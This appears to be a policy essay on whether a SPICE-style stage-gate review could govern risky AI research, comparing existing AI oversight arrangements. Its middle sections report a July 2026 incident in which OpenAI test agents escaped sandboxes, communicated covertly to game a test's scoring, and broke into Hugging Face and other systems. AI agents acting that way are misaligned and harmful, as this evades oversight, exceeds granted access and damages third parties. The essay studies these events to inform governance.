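SPICE may have had more influence on AI through its main funder, EPSRC, which published its own version of responsible innovation in 2013. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) expands that version into guidance for AI project teams. Teams reflect on their goals, their motives and their power over the communities they affect, and document what they do. The guidance relies on teams to examine themselves, which an earlier EPSRC trial suggests may not be enough. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*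 (2021) describes Owen and Nicola Goldberg's study of nanoscience researchers who had to submit a risk register with their grant applications. Most of the researchers wrote about fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety.

### How existing AI reviews compare with the gate

Stanford University runs the AI review most like the SPICE gate. Developers have also made if-then commitments, which are promises to put specified safeguards in place or stop if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. Since June 2026 the US government has had a framework for seeing models before release, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI brought outside assessors into their companies. The table compares these arrangements with SPICE and with a law that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026.

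| Review | Who decides | Step held back | Criteria | Is the public consulted? | Can the answer be no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE stage gate | Research councils, advised by an independent panel | Outdoor test | Safety, legality, communication, future applications, public views | Yes, through workshops | Yes |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Funding institute, advised by a faculty panel | Grant money | Risks to society and plans to reduce them | No, but the panel may suggest that researchers involve affected groups | Yes, though rarely |
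| If-then commitments | The developer | Further development or release | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | No | Yes, but the developer judges itself |
| Embedded assessors | The developer | None | Vary with the assessor's agreed role | No, but assessors can publish | No, they can only report |
| US pre-release framework | The developer on paper, sometimes the government in practice | Release | Not public | No known role | Not formally, but the government has other powers |
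| Amodei's proposed law | The government | Training, and use of a strong new model to build the next | Risk, judged partly by outside testing | Not among its main measures | Yes |

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they created the Stanford review to fill a gap in American research ethics. Under federal rules, ethics boards must protect a study's participants and should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research." Many boards decline to review AI research because much of it has no human participants. There was the same gap in ethics review for the SPICE testbed.

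Applicants for grants from Stanford's AI institute submit a short statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. The institute first picks the proposals it wants to fund. A panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science then reads the statements and may ask for changes. The institute releases no money until the review is complete. In rare cases the panel may recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision, as the research councils did with SPICE.

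In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once on all the large grants and on 29% of the small ones. The most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the involvement of diverse stakeholders, misuse, and who was represented in the data. In a survey, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These figures are encouraging, but they rely on what researchers said about their own work, and there was no comparison group. They also come from the review's founders, although interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme did some of the follow-up.

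Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, drew on five years' experience of the review to urge the US National Science Foundation to promote similar reflection in its own grants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires a one-page statement and lists the panel's recommendations among the criteria for choosing about 25 projects, each worth up to $75,000. Unlike the SPICE stage-gate, the review covers every proposal in the programme, so researchers know about it before they apply and it does not single anyone out. But it covers small academic projects that need the institute's money. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach reviews to other scarce resources, such as permission to hire.

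If-then commitments apply to much larger projects. Boulanin and colleagues list 12 companies with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many leading developers promised to publish such frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. On paper, this is a stronger power than the SPICE panel had. But the limits are hard to define. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says it is hard to tell when a model "significantly" improves someone's ability to make a biological weapon. Companies also disclose little about their tests, partly because they fear helping people evade them.

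The embedded assessors address that secrecy. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have access much like that of employees. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Assessors inside a company may find things that nobody would have chosen to submit to a panel like SPICE's, which reviewed what the research team sent it. But their main power is to publicise what they find, and the SPICE panel's advice could delay a test.

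The American government's framework is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for the government to have access to leading models for up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, argued that this amounted to licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. By contrast, the SPICE researchers had five written criteria, although they complained that the requirements kept changing.

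### Amodei's plan to gate training

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would place a gate earlier, before a developer trains a model. His proposed law would require the leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

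Like the SPICE gate, the power to block training would stop work before it produced what people feared. But that power depends on risk, so a safe model with an unwelcome purpose would presumably pass. The waiting period, by contrast, would apply even if nobody had found a problem, and its value would depend on what developers and evaluators did with the time.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by imposing costs that only large companies can bear. The SIPRI study gives the charge some support, since small companies reported that they could barely afford risk assessment. The charge is also more plausible because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's largest competitors, had backed Amodei's earlier call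 for a slowdown, and rules that market leaders favour deserve scrutiny.

There are two good replies. First, the plan is aimed at frontier developers, so it would first burden Anthropic and companies like it, and would affect small firms only if lawmakers defined its scope too broadly. Second, it asks for more than the industry usually accepts. Boulanin and colleagues found that large AI companies generally preferred voluntary pledges and light national regulation, and had lobbied against binding duties in Europe. A law that let the government stop their most valuable projects would be an odd way for these companies to seek an advantage, though it could still give them one if they also wrote the tests.

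## Whether the SPICE review would work for a risky AI experiment

Amodei's law is only a proposal, so nobody yet knows how a stage-gate for an AI experiment would perform. But in one now well-documented experiment that went badly wrong, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when the models got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

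### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need. This one, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit a weakness in a piece of software. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. Many copies of each model worked as agents, acting on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Each copy was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

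METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored answers so they could cheat, rather than to steal the answers. Many were stuck on impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

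Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and copied private code. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not know at the time that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

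Warning signs had appeared by late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. Staff took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about, and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were communicating again.

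### The evaluation under the five criteria

Nobody seems to have applied the SPICE criteria to this evaluation. The facts come from OpenAI and METR, but what a panel would have asked, and whether it would have helped, are inferences.

Safety would have been the hardest criterion to meet. A panel could have asked what would happen if a sandbox failed, how agents behaved when a task was impossible, who was watching them and who could stop the run. Asking who was watching might have been enough, because the panel could have learned beforehand that OpenAI was not running its monitors on these tests. Those monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, though that may be generous because it has refined its monitoring with the incident in mind.

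The panel could also have asked whether the test had to run with so few safeguards. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Restoring all of those instructions and software would have defeated the purpose of the test, so the panel would have had to weigh the value of an accurate measurement against the danger of running the test.

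Nobody could have foreseen some of the danger. The agents exploited flaws that nobody had yet discovered, and the scale of their cooperation was new. Even one of the outside investigators was surprised, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows. Other facts were known, but not to the people who needed them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that agents had been using a message board, although colleagues had seen it in May. A panel that relied on a risk register written by those leaders would not have known about it either.

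A statement of legal compliance would have described OpenAI's plan for its models to attack practice targets. A panel could have asked whose computers an escaped agent might reach and who would be responsible for the damage, but it could not have named the victims in advance. Besides Hugging Face, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used an account at another company. The test was lawful only as long as the sandbox contained the agents, so the legality criterion depended almost entirely on the first criterion.

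The SPICE team had to show that it could explain its project to outsiders. A plan for warning people whom the test might harm would have been more useful for OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer checking on its own data. A review panel could have asked OpenAI for emergency contacts and a deadline for telling those affected, though not for a list of who they would be.

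The experiment seems to meet the criterion on future applications easily, because it measured a dangerous ability in order to guard against it. But OpenAI justifies these tests mainly as preparation for releasing a model, and the model behind most of the attack was not for release. A panel could reasonably have asked what decision depended on the result. OpenAI might have had a good answer, since a company also needs to know what its internal models can do. Nobody could have told the panel how long the findings would stay useful, because other developers' models may soon have the same abilities.

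OpenAI does not mention any public consultation about the test. A panel could have asked how much risk to outsiders people would accept for a protective experiment, and whether OpenAI had asked companies that host other people's data. Most people would probably have approved of the purpose and asked about containment, much as participants in the SPICE workshops made safety a condition of the balloon test. But nobody knew that Hugging Face and its users were the likely victims, so nobody could have consulted them for that reason.

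The SPICE balloon could hardly have hurt anyone, but people argued about its purpose, whereas few would dispute the purpose of OpenAI's evaluation, which harmed another company. A panel reviewing ExploitGym should therefore have spent most of its time on safety, and the criteria that were new in the SPICE review would have added the least.

### The argument for transfer

One incident cannot settle whether such a gate suits AI research in general. Judging by how the gate worked in SPICE, an argument for transferring it needs six premises, which no advocate seems to have set out together:

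1. The research raises questions that safety and legal checks miss.
2. Someone outside the research team controls its money or permission.
3. There is a distinct step to hold back.
4. A panel can be both independent and informed.
5. The panel can learn the public's views in time.
6. Delay matters even if others continue.

ExploitGym only modestly supports the claim that ordinary checks miss something. A thorough safety review would have covered most of what went wrong, though it might not have considered whether outsiders had agreed to bear the risk. The claim is stronger for research on automating AI research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that such automation could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. An experiment in this area could be safe and lawful and still bring that outcome closer, just as critics said the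 SPICE experiment would bring geoengineering closer to deployment.

Even "routine testing", as OpenAI called its July evaluation, can raise wider questions. Stilgoe recalls that scientists in France ran thousands of field trials of genetically modified crops in the decade up to 1996 without attracting much notice. Over the next ten years the trials became the focus of a dispute about the future of farming, and activists destroyed some of them.

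### Who could withhold permission

The SPICE gate worked because the researchers needed someone else's money. Parkhill and Pidgeon report that the research councils held back the testbed's funding partly because peer reviewers had recommended doing so. OpenAI pays for its own experiments, and no outside body had to release funds before the tests resumed on 7 July. This is the most obvious obstacle to copying SPICE, because a company that funds its own work can ignore an advisory panel without losing funding.

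A government can require permission for research instead of controlling its funding. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how this happened with recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines, but only for researchers it funded. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, then made its own, stricter rules for all such research within the city limits, including a requirement for regular laboratory inspections.

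Public bodies that give researchers time on public computers could make review a condition of access, as the research councils did with the SPICE grant. This would probably need no new law, but it would mostly reach universities and small firms, because the companies with the strongest models have their own computing power. A licence for large training runs, as in Amodei's plan, would reach those companies.

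A licensing authority would face harder decisions than the SPICE panel did. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, supports giving the government power to block dangerous training and releases. But he thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He prefers a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research, which would not require officials to judge each model.

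### What the panel would hold back

The SPICE funders could hold back a single balloon launch, but AI research has few comparable moments. OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents from several models. The trouble had begun in May, while models were still in training, and companies often test and use a model internally before they finish developing it. A gate before the July tests would have come after agents had learned to leave one another messages, and a gate before training would have come too early for anyone to have seen the problem.

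By early July OpenAI had found evidence of a serious compromise and stopped the tests, and someone had to decide to restart them. That decision was as distinct a step as a balloon launch. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In August it was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) until smaller runs gave more evidence of safety. These are stage gates, although OpenAI decides for itself whether to proceed, as it did with GPT-2.

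An outside panel could step in at the same points, reviewing any restart after a serious incident or any training run above a certain size. A size limit would revive the dispute over thresholds in geoengineering, and a fairly small test of hacking ability might do more damage than a much larger training run. A rule about restarts avoids this problem because it depends on what has already gone wrong. But the panel would have to be available at short notice. OpenAI took the damaged service offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, whereas the SPICE panel met about half a year after the discussion that produced its criteria.

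### Whether a panel could be independent and informed

The five specialists on the SPICE panel could understand the experiment, which used a balloon and a hose, from documents. METR's investigation at OpenAI suggests that an AI panel would need much more time and data. Three investigators spent six days there and received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit, but it invited them back twice and gave them more data, and they revised their findings substantially each time.

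The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions, which excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model involved. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with AI companies, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators, affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions and says it noted in the report any important removals by OpenAI. Its candour makes the findings more credible, but a panel with the power to stop work should not have to worry about being invited back.

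A law could give reviewers a right of access and let a public body choose and pay them. Embedded assessors already show that outsiders can work inside an AI company. A panel reviewing a test beforehand would also have an easier job than METR had, because it could ask whether the monitors were on without needing 1,300 transcripts.

Even a well-informed panel would lack agreed standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models, and notes that developers' practices often depart from established risk management. The SPICE panel could rely on existing aviation rules for tethered balloons, but an AI panel would often have to decide for itself which risks are acceptable, which would give companies some reason to call its decisions arbitrary.

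### Whether the public could be heard in time

SPICE had little time for public engagement, even though the review covered one small test that was still months away. Parkhill and Pidgeon had to restrict their analysis of the three workshops to meet the stage-gate deadline, and planned to finish the full version by the end of 2011. *When Governance Lags* warns that methods which rely only on slow consensus-building may not keep up with fast-moving technologies, and AI companies start new tests far more often than anyone could hold workshops about them.

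Cambridge dealt with this by consulting people about a kind of research rather than a single experiment. Its review board held public meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976, and the city council adopted the rules in February 1977. Scientists explained their plans to non-specialists, and the board staged debates between rival safety proposals. The rules did not drive the field away, since the city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. This does not prove that the rules helped, because the city's universities would probably have attracted companies anyway.

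The same approach seems workable for AI. A public body could spend several months asking people which risks to outsiders are acceptable in a security test, or when AI should be allowed to help build its successor. A panel could then apply the answers to particular experiments within days. The answers would need regular revision, since people in early 2026 probably wouldn't have thought to set conditions for hundreds of agents conspiring to cheat on a test.

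### Whether delay matters if others continue

Postponing the SPICE test was enough to end it. But an AI company that postpones a risky experiment may fall behind while competitors develop the technology anyway.

Anthropic provided a real example in November 2026, when it disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

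In the AI Futures Project's model, the effect on the technology is much smaller. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The model relies on many uncertain assumptions, but its forecast suggests that holding back one training run for six weeks gives the world much less than six extra weeks to prepare.

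A gate's effect depends more on what it holds back than on how long it lasts. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's separate plan to wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if the practice lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence, at 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Gould and Bostock say the effect is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

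The strongest reply is that a delay can be worthwhile without slowing the whole field. If OpenAI had waited another week in July and used the time to turn on its monitors, it would probably have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face, whatever its competitors were doing. A single company can prevent its own accidents, but delaying a technology that several companies are close to building would require a gate that covers all of them. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.
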